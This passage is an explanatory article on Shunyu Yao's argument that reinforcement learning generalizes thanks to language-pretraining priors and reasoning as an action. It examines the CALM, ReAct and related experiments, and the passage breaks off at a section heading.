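# Shunyu Yao on why reinforcement learning began to generalize: language priors and reasoning

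## What Yao claims, and the terms the claim uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. For decades it produced specialists, such as programs that mastered Go and could do nothing else. In April 2025 the AI researcher Shunyu Yao claimed in a blog essay, *The Second Half*, that RL had begun to generalize, and offered an explanation. He argued that researchers had put most of their effort into learning algorithms, when their agents mainly lacked prior knowledge. In his account, training on text supplied that knowledge, and letting an agent reason in words before it acts made the knowledge usable in tasks that look little like ordinary text.

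According to Yu's *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (2026), Yao (姚顺雨) proposed ReAct, an early method for making language models alternate between reasoning and acting, and joined OpenAI in 2024 after a doctorate at Princeton, working there on AI agents. Yao has been chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent since December 2025 and has run its merged foundation-model department since July 2026 (中国基金报, *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职*, 2026). Another AI researcher, 姚顺宇 of Google DeepMind, is also called Shunyu Yao in Latin letters.

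### Rewards, policies and priors

People play a text game by reading descriptions and typing commands. Suppose a small one starts in a hallway with two exits. "Go north" leads to a kitchen with a lamp on the table, and "go south" leads to an empty cellar, where the game ends. In the kitchen, the player can type "take lamp", which earns one point and ends the game, or "leave", which ends the game with no points. The program that plays is the agent. Its actions are the commands, and its reward is the point. The rooms, the available commands and the scoring make up the environment. The agent chooses commands using a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that gives each available command a probability.

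If the policy starts by choosing commands at random, half the games end in the cellar, a quarter end when the player leaves the kitchen, and a quarter earn the point. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the commands from winning games more probable. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes RL on a language model the same way, as changing the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so that its most probable outputs are more likely to earn a high reward.

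"Go north" is a harder case than "take lamp" because it brings no reward by itself. Many algorithms therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward an action will bring. Under the random policy, "go north" is worth half a point, since half the visits to the kitchen end with the lamp, and "go south" is worth zero. As the agent gets better at taking the lamp, the value of "go north" rises towards one point.

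Nothing in this procedure requires the agent to know what a lamp is. The commands might as well be numbered buttons. With two buttons that does no harm, but a real text game may accept a great many commands and pay out only after several right ones in a row. If there are a hundred commands at every turn and the agent needs five particular ones in order, random play succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, and until it succeeds there is no reward to learn from. A person would read that the cellar is dark and go looking for a light. What the person brings to the game is a prior in Yao's sense: the knowledge and habits an agent has before it receives any reward. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a probability distribution that they fix before seeing the data.)

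Language pretraining gives a model priors without having it play any games. A developer trains a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model. To predict well, it has to learn a lot about the world the text describes. Yao gave an example in a June 2026 talk, which is transcribed in English in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). He said that in the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, people were thrilled that a model could continue "The capital of China is" with "Beijing".

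Developers then adapt the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further to imitate examples of the output they want. In RL, the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei, whom Yao's essay mentions as a colleague, regards imitation as useful for getting a model to succeed some of the time. After that, he thinks the model does better to learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from a human's. Starting with imitation addresses the ten-billion-attempts problem, because RL can strengthen a success only if the agent sometimes reaches one. A good prior is another way to make sure that it does.

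### The five premises

*The Second Half* covers more than RL, and the argument about RL fills only its middle part. It has five premises.

1. RL has three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors. Researchers worked mostly on the first. Yao lists some of the algorithms that came out of this (REINFORCE, DQN, PPO and others) and points to the classic textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which in Yao's description covers algorithms thoroughly and the other two components hardly at all.

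2. OpenAI then turned to environments, and this got it only part of the way. Its Gym project put many games into one standard form, so that researchers could run the same algorithm on any of them. World of Bits and Universe went further and tried to make the web, or the whole computer, into a game. The plan was to turn every digital world into an environment and then solve it with a clever algorithm. OpenAI had great success with the video game Dota and with robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation or computer use. Nor did the agents transfer: training in one domain gave them no ability in another.

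3. The missing component was the priors. Language pretraining put common sense and knowledge of language into a model, and OpenAI could then fine-tune the model into WebGPT, which answers questions by browsing the web, or into ChatGPT. RL played no part in creating these priors.

4. The priors suited chat much better than video games or the control of a computer, which are further from the text of the internet. SFT or RL applied directly to those domains generalized poorly. (Yao had run into this with CALM, a text-game agent built on GPT-2.) The remedy was to add reasoning to the action space, the set of all actions an agent may choose from. The agent can now produce a thought, a piece of text written for itself, which leaves the outside world as it was but changes what the agent conditions on when it next acts.

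5. Once the priors and the reasoning are in place, the RL algorithm may be the most trivial part. Yao credits the combination with OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, the Chinese model R1, and agents that carry out research online or operate a computer.

Yao describes the outcome as "RL finally generalizes", meaning that a single recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, International Mathematical Olympiad-level mathematics, mouse-and-keyboard tasks, and long-form question answering. A year earlier, Yao writes, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea. The essay's other theme is evaluation. Yao argues that if the recipe can improve scores on almost any benchmark, deciding what to train AI to do and measuring whether the result is useful matter more than inventing another training method.

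"Generalizes" has two meanings here. A recipe generalizes if the same ingredients work on many tasks, even when each task needs its own training. An agent generalizes if training on one task makes it better at another, which is called transfer. The complaint in the second premise is about agents, while the list of five tasks is about a recipe. A laboratory could in principle apply one recipe five times and end up with five specialized agents. Yao evidently means both. Yao contrasts a new method built for one task, which might improve results on it by 5%, with the next o-series model, which improves them by 30% "without explicitly targeting it". That would be transfer, or close to it, but the figures look like illustrations, and Yao gives no source for them.

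The five tasks also differ in how easily a computer can score them. According to SemiAnalysis, RL on language models worked best where success is clearly defined, as in code and mathematics, and reasoning models struggled to improve where it isn't. Creative writing and long-form answers lack a clear definition of success, so they are the tasks on Yao's list that most need separate evidence.

The link between the second premise and the third is weaker. Yao lists the ingredients of the recipe as language pretraining, scale in data and computing power, and reasoning combined with acting, but the division into algorithm, environment and priors has no separate place for scale. The models behind ChatGPT were far larger than the agents that OpenAI trained in Universe and also had better priors, so the history alone cannot show how much each difference mattered. Dota is the best evidence for Yao's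 view, since OpenAI used an enormous amount of computation on its Dota agent and still got a specialist.

### What Yao hedges, and where reasoning belongs

Yao is confident that RL now generalizes but much less confident about how to rank its components. *The Second Half* puts the priors first, but says only that the most important part "might not even be" the algorithm or the environment, that the algorithm "might be" the most trivial part, and that "maybe" researchers should have reversed their priorities. Yao writes "I apologize for not fully making sense of it here" about why reasoning helps, and suggests that the subject may need its own post. The essay offers an intuitive explanation, which uses a choice between boxes, and an abstract one, "language generalizes through reasoning in agents", which is closer to a restatement of the finding than a reason for it. The fourth premise is therefore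 an observation that reasoning helps, together with a conjecture about why.

The essay grew out of talks that Yao gave at Columbia University and in Stanford's course 224N, on natural language processing. Yao acknowledges using OpenAI's deep research tool to read the slides and write a draft, so some of the phrasing may be the software's, and a single "might" may be weak evidence of Yao's view. Still, the hedges appear each time Yao ranks the components, and the apology is hard to read as anyone's but Yao's.

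Yao's summary pairs "the right RL priors", meaning language pretraining, with the right "RL environment", so the fifth premise does not mean that only priors matter. The change to the environment is the addition of reasoning as an action. RL usually defines the set of available actions as part of the environment, and the algorithm has to work with whatever set it gets. The old order of priority was algorithm, then environment, with priors ignored. Yao reverses this to priors, then environment, then algorithm.

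Yao's choice to count reasoning as part of the environment is open to dispute. By his account, a thought does not affect the outside world, so one could equally count it as part of the policy, as extra computation the agent does before it acts. This would not change any experimental result, but it might change the ranking, because adding reasoning is the main thing the essay credits to the environment. Without it, the environment has a weaker claim to second place.

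### How Yao has restated the view

In a September 2025 interview with the Chinese podcaster Zhang Xiaojun, Yao described language as a tool that people invented to generalize. This partly fills a gap in the essay, which never quite explains why the useful priors came from text and not from, say, video. If people developed language to carry what they learned in one situation over to another, then a model trained on text starts with descriptions that already work across many situations. The idea is suggestive, but it can't be tested in that form.

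Yao next restated the claim on June 5, 2026, in a conversation with the Tencent executive Dowson Tong at a Tencent conference in Beijing. Yao said that AlphaGo's method suited Go and perhaps other board games, and that a translation model could only translate. Pretraining and post-training (the SFT and RL that come after it) had changed that, Yao said, and amounted to a "universal hammer" that can strike any nail. The image also appears in the Chinese transcript, 凤凰网科技's *姚顺雨汤道生对话实录* (2026). Asked about Tencent's new model, Hy3 preview, Yao answered that there was no secret, that a developer should get the infrastructure and the data right, and that the algorithm is "relatively simple" by comparison. 黄 (2026), in *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会*, gives the Chinese wording. Yao described finding good problems to solve as harder, and did not say that infrastructure and data were the hard part.

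Yao used "environment" in a more everyday sense in this talk than in the essay. Yao called it very important, giving the example that an agent with no tool for ordering food cannot order any. Yao considered context, meaning what a model is told about a particular person or company, even more important. Yao also made stronger claims about generalization than in the essay, calling it the most basic difference between large language models and earlier AI and saying that even a team that wants only a coding agent needs data on chat, search, following instructions and reasoning. In Sinica Podcast's transcript, Yao adds that the chat and search abilities developed with Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao can carry over to its other products. This is a claim of transfer in the strict sense, but Yao offered no measurements for it. It also suited the occasion, since it implies an advantage for a company with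 as many products as Tencent.

In *姚顺雨答：腾讯AI真的慢了吗？* (2026), the Chinese outlet 夕小瑶科技说 contrasted Yao's two versions of the "second half". On its reading, the dividing line in 2025 was that evaluation had become more important than training, and in 2026 it was that problems had become harder to find than methods. The two versions are closer than this suggests, because Yao had already announced a shift "from solving problems to defining problems" in the essay. A larger change is that in June Yao treated the hammer as a settled fact and did not explain again why text and reasoning should have produced it. Yao did not treat the method as final, however. In the talk, Yao named the search for new research paradigms as one of the three main parts of AI work and called it bleak that everyone was copying the same line of development.

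## Language priors in Yao's text-game experiments

Yao's interest in priors goes back to doctoral work on text games. In the acknowledgements of the dissertation *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) recalls telling the adviser Karthik Narasimhan in 2019 that GPT-2 "looks quite promising and should just solve text games". GPT-2 did not solve them, and Yao adds that Zork I, one of the best-known text games, remained unsolved five years later. The experiments are still useful because they come closer than the essay does to separating what a language prior gives an agent from what RL adds.

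Yao's use of "prior" overlaps with the statistical one, since a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible command before it receives any reward. But reinforcement learning has no equivalent of Bayes' rule, which specifies exactly how evidence should change a prior, to determine how much a reward should change the model's probabilities. Careless training can destroy the knowledge those probabilities reflect.

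Yao's priors also differ from the biases built into a network's design. Many text-game agents read descriptions with a recurrent network, which takes in text one word at a time. Such a network tends to treat descriptions that differ by one word as similar, and so gives them similar values. This helps when the word is trivial, but hurts if it is "lantern" and the next room is dark. The bias contains no information about what lanterns do, but pretraining can supply some.

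### Why text games need a prior

Text games like Zork have a parser, a program that interprets the player's commands. *TextWorld* (2018), which introduced a system for generating such games, describes one of the player's biggest challenges as working out which commands the parser will understand. Zork I recognizes 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Very few are what researchers call admissible, meaning that the parser understands them and they change the state of the game, and a random attempt is typically something like "eat troll with egg."

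It isn't enough for a command to be admissible, either. Early in Zork I, the player stands in a living room with a rug and a door that is nailed shut. Moving the rug uncovers a trap door. A person would probably try moving the rug before knocking on the door, and would never consider most of the other commands.

Before 2020, researchers mostly avoided this problem. NAIL, an agent by Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues, relied on handwritten rules. Yao's dissertation gives the example of a rule that turns on the lantern if the text mentions both a lantern and the dark. Other agents received the admissible commands from Jericho, a benchmark of text games written for human players. Jericho's software finds these commands by trying each combination of verb and object in the game's simulator and checking whether anything changes. Researchers call the resulting list a handicap, meaning help given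 to a weaker player, as in golf.

### CALM: a language model proposes, a value network chooses

In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules and the list with a language model called the Contextual Action Language Model (CALM).

1. They collected 426 transcripts, covering 590 games, from a group called ClubFloyd that meets regularly to play text games. The players were experienced but often new to the particular game, and they made plenty of mistakes. For the main model, the researchers left out every transcript of a game they planned to test on.

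2. They fine-tuned GPT-2, in a version with 117 million parameters (adjustable weights), to predict the command a player typed next. The model saw the previous description, the previous command and the current description.

3. In a test game, the model proposes its 30 most probable commands on every turn. A small classifier, which learns from the game's replies, removes those that look inadmissible.

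4. A separate value network, the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), estimates the future reward Q(o, a) of each remaining command a, given the description o. The agent picks commands at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so it favours high values but still explores.

5. After each turn, training moves Q(o, a) towards r + γ max Q(o′, a′). Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the new description, the maximum runs over the commands available next, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The value network trains for a million steps on each game, starting from nothing each time.

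The two networks contribute differently, as a logged game of Zork I shows. The agent is up a tree beside a nest with a jewelled egg in it. GPT-2's proposals include "get egg", "take egg" and "eat egg". All three are sensible English, but eating the egg is a bad idea. The value network rates them at 17.03, 17.02 and 16.99, and the agent tries to eat the egg. The game automatically picks up the egg first, then blocks the attempt to eat it, and awards five points. The three commands therefore have the same effect on the score, which is all the value network learns from.

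The researchers tested the system on 28 Jericho games. They divided each game's score by the maximum possible and averaged the results.

| Agent | Average normalized score |
|---|---|
| CALM | 9.4% |
| CALM with a fifth of the transcripts | 8.1% |
| CALM without pretraining | 6.8% |
| CALM with word-pair counts in place of GPT-2 | 5.5% |
| CALM with random choice among the proposals | 1.8% |
| NAIL (handwritten rules) | 5.6% |
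| DRRN with the game's list of admissible commands | 13.0% |

CALM outscored the rules but not the agent that received the list. It also needed both the transcripts and RL. Without training on the transcripts, GPT-2 could not produce commands that the parser accepted, so any information about rugs and lanterns from pretraining was useless to the agent. Choosing randomly among CALM's proposals scored only 1.8%, so most of the final score depended on RL.

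The cleanest test of the language prior is the version without pretraining, which used the same network and transcripts but started from random weights. It scored 2.6 points lower than the pretrained version. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the researchers ran each variant only once, against five runs for the main system, and because two games, Inhumane and Snacktime, account for about 2.4 of the 2.6 points. Over all 28 games, the pretrained version did better on 13 and worse on 4, and neither version made any progress on the other 11. In Library, the version without pretraining scored 13.8 points against 9.0. Pretraining probably did help, since the pretrained version also did better in Zork I (30.4 points against 11.3) and since a pretrained model with a fifth of the transcripts beat a model without pretraining that had all of them.

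CALM also gives some support to the people Yao later criticized for concentrating on algorithms. During training, the agent often reached a high score by chance but couldn't reach it reliably. Yao and colleagues calculated that an agent able to repeat its best result on every game would have averaged 14.7%, more than any agent they compared. The gap between 14.7% and 9.4% is about twice the gap they attributed to pretraining. Some of those best results were presumably luck, so 14.7% is an upper limit rather than a prediction. Still, the proposed actions were good enough for a much better score than the learning algorithm achieved.

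### What carried over to new games

A single language model proposed commands for all 28 games, none of which it had seen. This part of the agent generalized, but the researchers had to train a new value network for every game.

In *The Second Half*, Yao condenses this to doing "SFT / RL on top of" GPT-2 and finding that the agent took millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer to another. The researchers froze GPT-2 after fine-tuning because they feared that training on one game's rewards would spoil its general knowledge, so RL did not change it, though a reader of the essay would naturally suppose it had. The network that failed to transfer was small and had no pretraining. CALM is therefore poor evidence for the essay's claim that RL applied directly to a pretrained model generalizes badly outside chat.

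Vaithilingam Sudhakar, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model-In-The-Loop*, came closer to testing that claim. They kept training CALM's GPT-2 during play, on commands from the agent's own games. The average score on ten Jericho games rose from 20.1% to 24.0%, but only when they favoured commands that had raised the score or moved the player to a new location, using location data from the game's software. Training on commands without this selection lowered the average to 19.1%. The updated models showed no consistent benefit on other games. This supports Yao's recollection, although the method imitates selected moves and is only loosely RL.

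Yao's essay also calls CALM the first agent built on a pretrained language model. Yao's earlier *Research Statement* calls it "one of the first", which is easier to defend. The CALM paper cites 2019 work by Jack Urbanek and colleagues, who trained BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to produce dialogue and actions in a fantasy setting, though without RL. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) lists another text-game agent, by Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and colleagues, that used the pretrained model ALBERT. CALM's more distinctive contribution was to have a pretrained model generate the commands and RL choose among them.

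### Playing with the words removed

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested whether a value network that learns only from the score uses the meaning of the text, by removing that meaning. They used the DRRN without CALM and let Jericho supply the admissible commands. They hashed every description and command to a number ("move rug" might become 0x3a04), then converted each number to a fixed list of random values. The same text always gave the same code, but changing a single word gave an unrelated one.

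The agent did as well with codes as with real text, though a person could hardly play a game written in codes. Over 12 games, its average final score was .25 with codes and .21 with real text, where 1 is the maximum. Most of the difference comes from one game, Pentari, where the score nearly doubled with codes, so the averages don't show that meaning is harmful. Still, the agent did worse with codes only in Zork I.

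The way the researchers trained and tested the agents explains this. An agent plays the same game thousands of times, gets nearly the same responses each time, and is tested on that same game. To score well, it needs to recognize a situation it has met before and recall which command earned a reward there. Knowing that lanterns give light would help it with a dark room it had never entered, but the training never rewards it for that. The list of admissible commands makes memorizing even easier by limiting the choices to a small number. Yao's dissertation describes the agent as using language "as markers".

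The agent does need detailed markers. When the researchers cut each description down to the name of the current location, the average fell to .12, because situations that called for different commands now looked the same.

*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, a later paper by Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), limits the result further. It points out that the earlier experiment coded the latest message, the player's possessions and the room description separately, so two situations with the same possessions still shared part of their code. Gu and colleagues built an agent that combined learned text representations with a single code for the overall state of the game. Removing the text representations lowered the average over six games from .36 to .21 and the Zork I score from 51.2 to 4.1. With only a single code for the whole state, a change as small as a window left ajar gives a familiar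 room an entirely new code, so even an agent that mostly memorizes gains from treating similar situations alike. None of these agents was pretrained, however, so the result concerns the structure of the text and not knowledge of the world.

Meaning ought to matter most when the game changes, and the 2021 paper includes a small test of this. Yao and colleagues trained one version of the agent on the additional task of reconstructing the command that came between two successive descriptions. This made the network retain information that it didn't need for predicting the score. They then froze the text-reading parts of several agents trained on Zork I and trained new value estimates on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The version with the additional task scored about 1 point out of a possible 7. Agents trained from scratch on Zork III scored about 0.4 at best, with ten times as many steps. The agent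 given random codes in place of text scored about 0.3, and the ordinary agent scored even lower, although it had read real text throughout Zork I.

That last result fits Yao's later argument well. RL had fitted the agent's reading so closely to one game's rewards that this reading hurt its performance in the next game. But the evidence comes from one pair of games, which the researchers chose as the two most similar in the benchmark, and a score of 1 out of 7 is very low.

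### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook that Yao faults for neglecting priors, denies that predicting text supplies a prior. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested a view close to Yao's, that imitating people gives a model a good prior for learning from experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth that one can later check. "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth," he said. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so beliefs about it can be right or wrong. A model that predicts text, he argued, has no goal and so no right thing to say.

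CALM partly answers this. A text game has ground truth by Sutton's own standard, since the score determines which commands were good. GPT-2's pretraining involved no score, yet the agent with that pretraining earned more points than the agent without it. If the comparison holds up on more than one run, then predicting text did produce a useful hint about the ground truth, once there was one to check it against. Patel made the same point in general terms in an October 2025 follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that imitation can obviously help models learn better from ground truth. Sutton could reply that the knowledge became a prior only when somebody added a goal. That seems right, but it doesn't count against Yao's view, because he always meant to add one.

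The experiments don't refute other parts of Sutton's position. Sutton complains that language models don't change when something unexpected happens to them, and that is true of CALM's frozen GPT-2. It would keep proposing the same useless command in the same situation, and only the value network learned to avoid it. The comparison also can't show that text prediction was sufficient, since both versions had first imitated human players, and GPT-2 without that training produced nothing usable.

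Sutton's broader worry is about the long run. He grants that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but says that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to methods that learn from experience and keep improving with more computing power. CALM used one size of GPT-2 and one training budget per game, so its results provide no evidence about what happens as model size and training budget grow.

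## Reasoning as an action

CALM's agent could only type commands. In *The Second Half*, Yao recalls finding this kind of learning odd, because people can play a game they have never seen reasonably well immediately. His explanation was that people can think as well as issue commands. A player outside a dungeon can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so a weapon would help; that no weapon is in sight, so one may be locked away; and that chest 3 is in cabinet 2, so the search should start there.

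### Thoughts in the action space

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this observation. At each step, the agent's policy π(a | c) chooses an action a from the action space A, given the context c, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far. *ReAct* enlarges A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all strings of language. If the agent picks a command a from A, the environment returns an observation o, and the next context is (c, a, o). If it picks a thought l from L, the environment returns no observation, and the next context is (c, l).

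If the agent thinks exactly once before acting, the probability of a command a is the sum of π(l | c) × π(a | c, l) over all possible thoughts l. For thinking to help, the agent has to be likely to produce a good thought, and that thought has to make the right command more likely. Language pretraining plausibly helps with both. A model has probably read few transcripts in which somebody types "go to cabinet 2", but many passages in which somebody works out what they need and where it might be. After such a passage, the command is easy to predict. This seems the most natural reading of Yao's claim that reasoning makes the priors usable.

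The drawback is the size of L. Random search already fails in Zork, which has 200 billion possible four-word commands, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^94 different twenty-token thoughts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that learning in the enlarged action space "requires strong language priors".

### Yao's boxes

*The Second Half* presents the same difficulty as a puzzle. One of two boxes holds $1 million and the other is empty, so a random pick is worth $500,000 on average. With N more empty boxes, the average falls to $1 million/(N + 2), which is $100,000 for eight extra boxes and approaches zero as N grows. The extra boxes stand for thoughts, which earn nothing themselves. Yao answers that a person has seen these empty boxes in all kinds of games, and that choosing them is preparation for choosing the box with the money.

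Yao's answer doesn't quite fit his puzzle, because opening an empty box ends the game and so can't prepare the agent for anything. After a thought, the agent still faces the same two boxes, but is better or worse informed. Suppose an agent picks at random among two boxes and 998 useless thoughts until it opens a box. It will have 499 thoughts on average, then open the right box half the time. If delay carries no penalty, the game is still worth $500,000. If the agent has only ten moves, it will open a box about 2% of the time, and the game is worth about $10,000. With infinitely many thoughts to choose from, an agent choosing at random would think forever. Yao is right that the value falls to zero, but it falls because of delay, not because the agent is more likely to pick the wrong box.

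A prior changes this by making some thoughts much more likely than others. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent thinks once and then opens a box. 60% of the time, the thought is useful and raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%. Otherwise, the thought has no effect. The game is then worth 0.6 × $900,000 + 0.4 × $500,000 = $740,000 on average. If every unhelpful thought instead led the agent to the empty box, the value would drop to $540,000. If useful thoughts then came only half the time, it would be $450,000, less than the $500,000 the agent would average without thinking.

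These numbers hold only if the agent has a clue to reason from, such as a label or a difference in weight, and knows what the clue means. Thinking brings no new observation, so it can't raise the odds above one half if the agent can't tell the boxes apart. The agent's knowledge of what the clue means comes from the prior, and thinking applies that knowledge to the case at hand.

### ReAct: thoughts without reinforcement learning

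Yao and colleagues tested the idea on PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without changing its weights. They prompted the model with one or more worked examples, in which a person had written thoughts between the actions, followed by a new task. For comparison, they also prompted it with the same examples with the thoughts deleted.

One test was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to find some paper and examine it under a desk lamp. Some games take an expert more than 50 steps. For each of six task types, the researchers wrote out three solved games and made six prompts, one for each ordered pair of games. Another test was WebShop, a simulated shopping site that Yao had helped build. It lists 1.18 million real products, and the agent has to buy one that meets a written request.

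| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompted, with thoughts) | 71% | 40.0% |
| Prompted, without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Trained by imitation | 37% | 29.1% |
| Trained by imitation, then RL | not tested | 28.7% |
| Human experts | not tested | 59.6% |

The prompted ALFWorld figures are for the best of the six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% over all six, and its worst prompt (48%) still beat the best one without thoughts. The gap looks smaller in the results for individual task types, where each agent seems to get credit for its best prompt on that type. The simple averages of those results are 75% with thoughts and 64% without. Thoughts may have helped partly by making the model less dependent on a lucky choice of examples.

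The content of the thoughts mattered. In one variant, the thoughts only restated what the agent could see and what it still had to do, and the best prompt reached 53%. This agent lost track of which subgoal came next and failed to work out where an object was likely to be. Common sense from pretraining should help with both.

Thoughts helped much less when the model used Wikipedia to answer questions. They raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on Fever, a fact-checking test. Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the three simpler kinds. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful examples, they did best with ReAct. So language pretraining alone did not teach the models to mix thoughts and actions well, at least at those sizes.

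*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) criticizes the ALFWorld test because the worked examples always came from the same type of task as the new game, and the thoughts in them consistently guided the agent towards success. Deleting the thoughts therefore also deleted a person's advice on how to solve that type of task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Because ReAct was given these examples, it also did not reproduce what had impressed Yao, which was people's ability to manage a new game with no examples.

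The WebShop comparison with trained agents has a different weakness. According to Yao's dissertation, those agents used BART and BERT, which are also pretrained language models but far smaller than PaLM. PaLM matched them without thoughts, so only the ten points gained by adding thoughts are evidence for reasoning.

None of ReAct's main results involved RL, though the paper mentions combining the method with RL as future work. The results support Yao's premise that reasoning helps a pretrained model to act, but they do not show whether RL generalizes once reasoning is available or whether the choice of RL algorithm matters.

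### When reinforcement learning makes an agent think

It isn't obvious why RL should strengthen thoughts if they earn no reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies this question using a model called a thought Markov decision process, which separates the state of the world, s, from the agent's state of mind, τ. An ordinary action changes s and may earn a reward, whereas a thought changes only τ. The discount γ applies to every step, including thoughts.

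Their first result is that the best possible policy never thinks. If a policy has k thoughts and then takes an action, a policy that takes the same action immediately gets the same reward k steps sooner. Thinking can help only while the policy is imperfect. Training switches from acting to thinking in a given situation only if γ × v(s, τ′) is greater than the value of every action, where v(s, τ′) is the value of continuing from the new state of mind τ′. In the boxes example with γ = 0.9, a thought that leads to a 90% chance of the money is worth $810,000, against $500,000 for opening a box immediately, so RL would make that thought more likely. But if the money is in the same box every time, the agent will eventually learn which one, and from then on thinking only delays the reward.

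The starting policy therefore decides whether thinking emerges. Hanna and Corrado also give a condition under which thoughts make learning easier in tasks with a single goal. Let p₀ be the chance of reaching the goal without the thought, p₁ the chance after it, and p_c the chance that the agent has the thought. If p_c × p₁ > p₀, thoughts lower an upper bound on the exploration that RL needs. The made-up numbers just meet this condition, since 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 > 0.5. The condition is strict because it counts every attempt without the useful thought as a failure.

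To check whether real language models are in this position, Hanna and Corrado had eleven of them add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy was between 0% and 7% when the models had to answer at once and between 29% and 96% with "thinking". But the researchers wrote the thoughts and included the correct running totals, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test therefore shows that p₁ is much larger than p₀, but doesn't measure p_c, the part that depends most on the prior. It also shows a limit of the theorem about never thinking, which assumes that a policy can represent the best action for every situation. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per token may be unable to add five numbers at once, in which case thinking would remain useful however long training lasted.

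Their other experiment closely resembles Yao's whole argument on a small scale. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A and B, which have no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitates a player who heads for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left after a B. RL then rewards it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, which it has never had to do as one task. The pretrained agent learned this quickly: it output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without the letters. A pretrained agent without the letters learned it slowly, apparently because a few steps in one direction could also trigger the habit it had learned in pretraining. Both the prior and the thoughts helped, as Yao would expect, but the experiment involved no language.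 The letters were useful because pretraining had connected them to useful behaviour, and pretraining on text is one way to get many such connections.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar dependence in language models. They applied the same RL training to two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both models scored low at first, and training raised Qwen to about 60% and Llama to about 30%. Before any RL, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

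The researchers then changed Llama's starting policy by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that displayed these habits. After the same RL, it did as well as Qwen, even when all the solutions in the fine-tuning data were wrong. It stayed at 30–35% when the data contained empty thoughts, or meaningless filler of the same length. In another version, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rewritten to show the habits. This also closed the gap with Qwen, but similar text with few signs of the habits did not.

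This is some of the best evidence for Yao's emphasis on priors, because the researchers changed the prior and held the RL fixed. It also makes the claim more specific. Both models had been pretrained on language, so pretraining alone was not enough, and Llama lacked reasoning habits rather than facts about arithmetic. But those habits may not be necessary. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B reached 99% on Countdown through RL without being taught them first. The set-up was different and the puzzles may have been easier, but Llama's 30% was evidently not a fixed limit of the model.

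One experiment shows that RL can bring out a way of thinking a model already has. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode and a direct mode, which share the same weights, and the prompt selects between them. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL in direct mode only. Its accuracy on 90 AIME mathematics competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and used words like "wait" much more often. Before this training, the model already scored 74% in thinking mode.

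Zhu and colleagues then identified a small part of the network's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes. When they reset that part to its original values in the trained model, 75% of the improvement disappeared. When they exaggerated RL's weight changes without further training, the model began to write the marker that closes a block of thoughts, though it had never opened one. In Hanna and Corrado's terms, the model started with a worse policy and a better one, and RL mostly trained it to switch to the better one. The better policy came from the developers' earlier training of a thinking mode, so it is a prior in Yao's broad sense, but language pretraining alone did not supply it.

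Two other papers examine what the prior and the environment must provide. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess, where researchers can control all the training data. Models that predicted their pretraining data better generally performed better after a given amount of RL, and reward rose faster in models pretrained on more data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that rewarding only final answers can produce step-by-step reasoning that extends to harder problems, provided that the training includes enough easy ones. This adds a requirement to Yao's account, since the environment has to contain problems of suitable difficulty as well as allow thoughts as actions.

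### Why thoughts can fade

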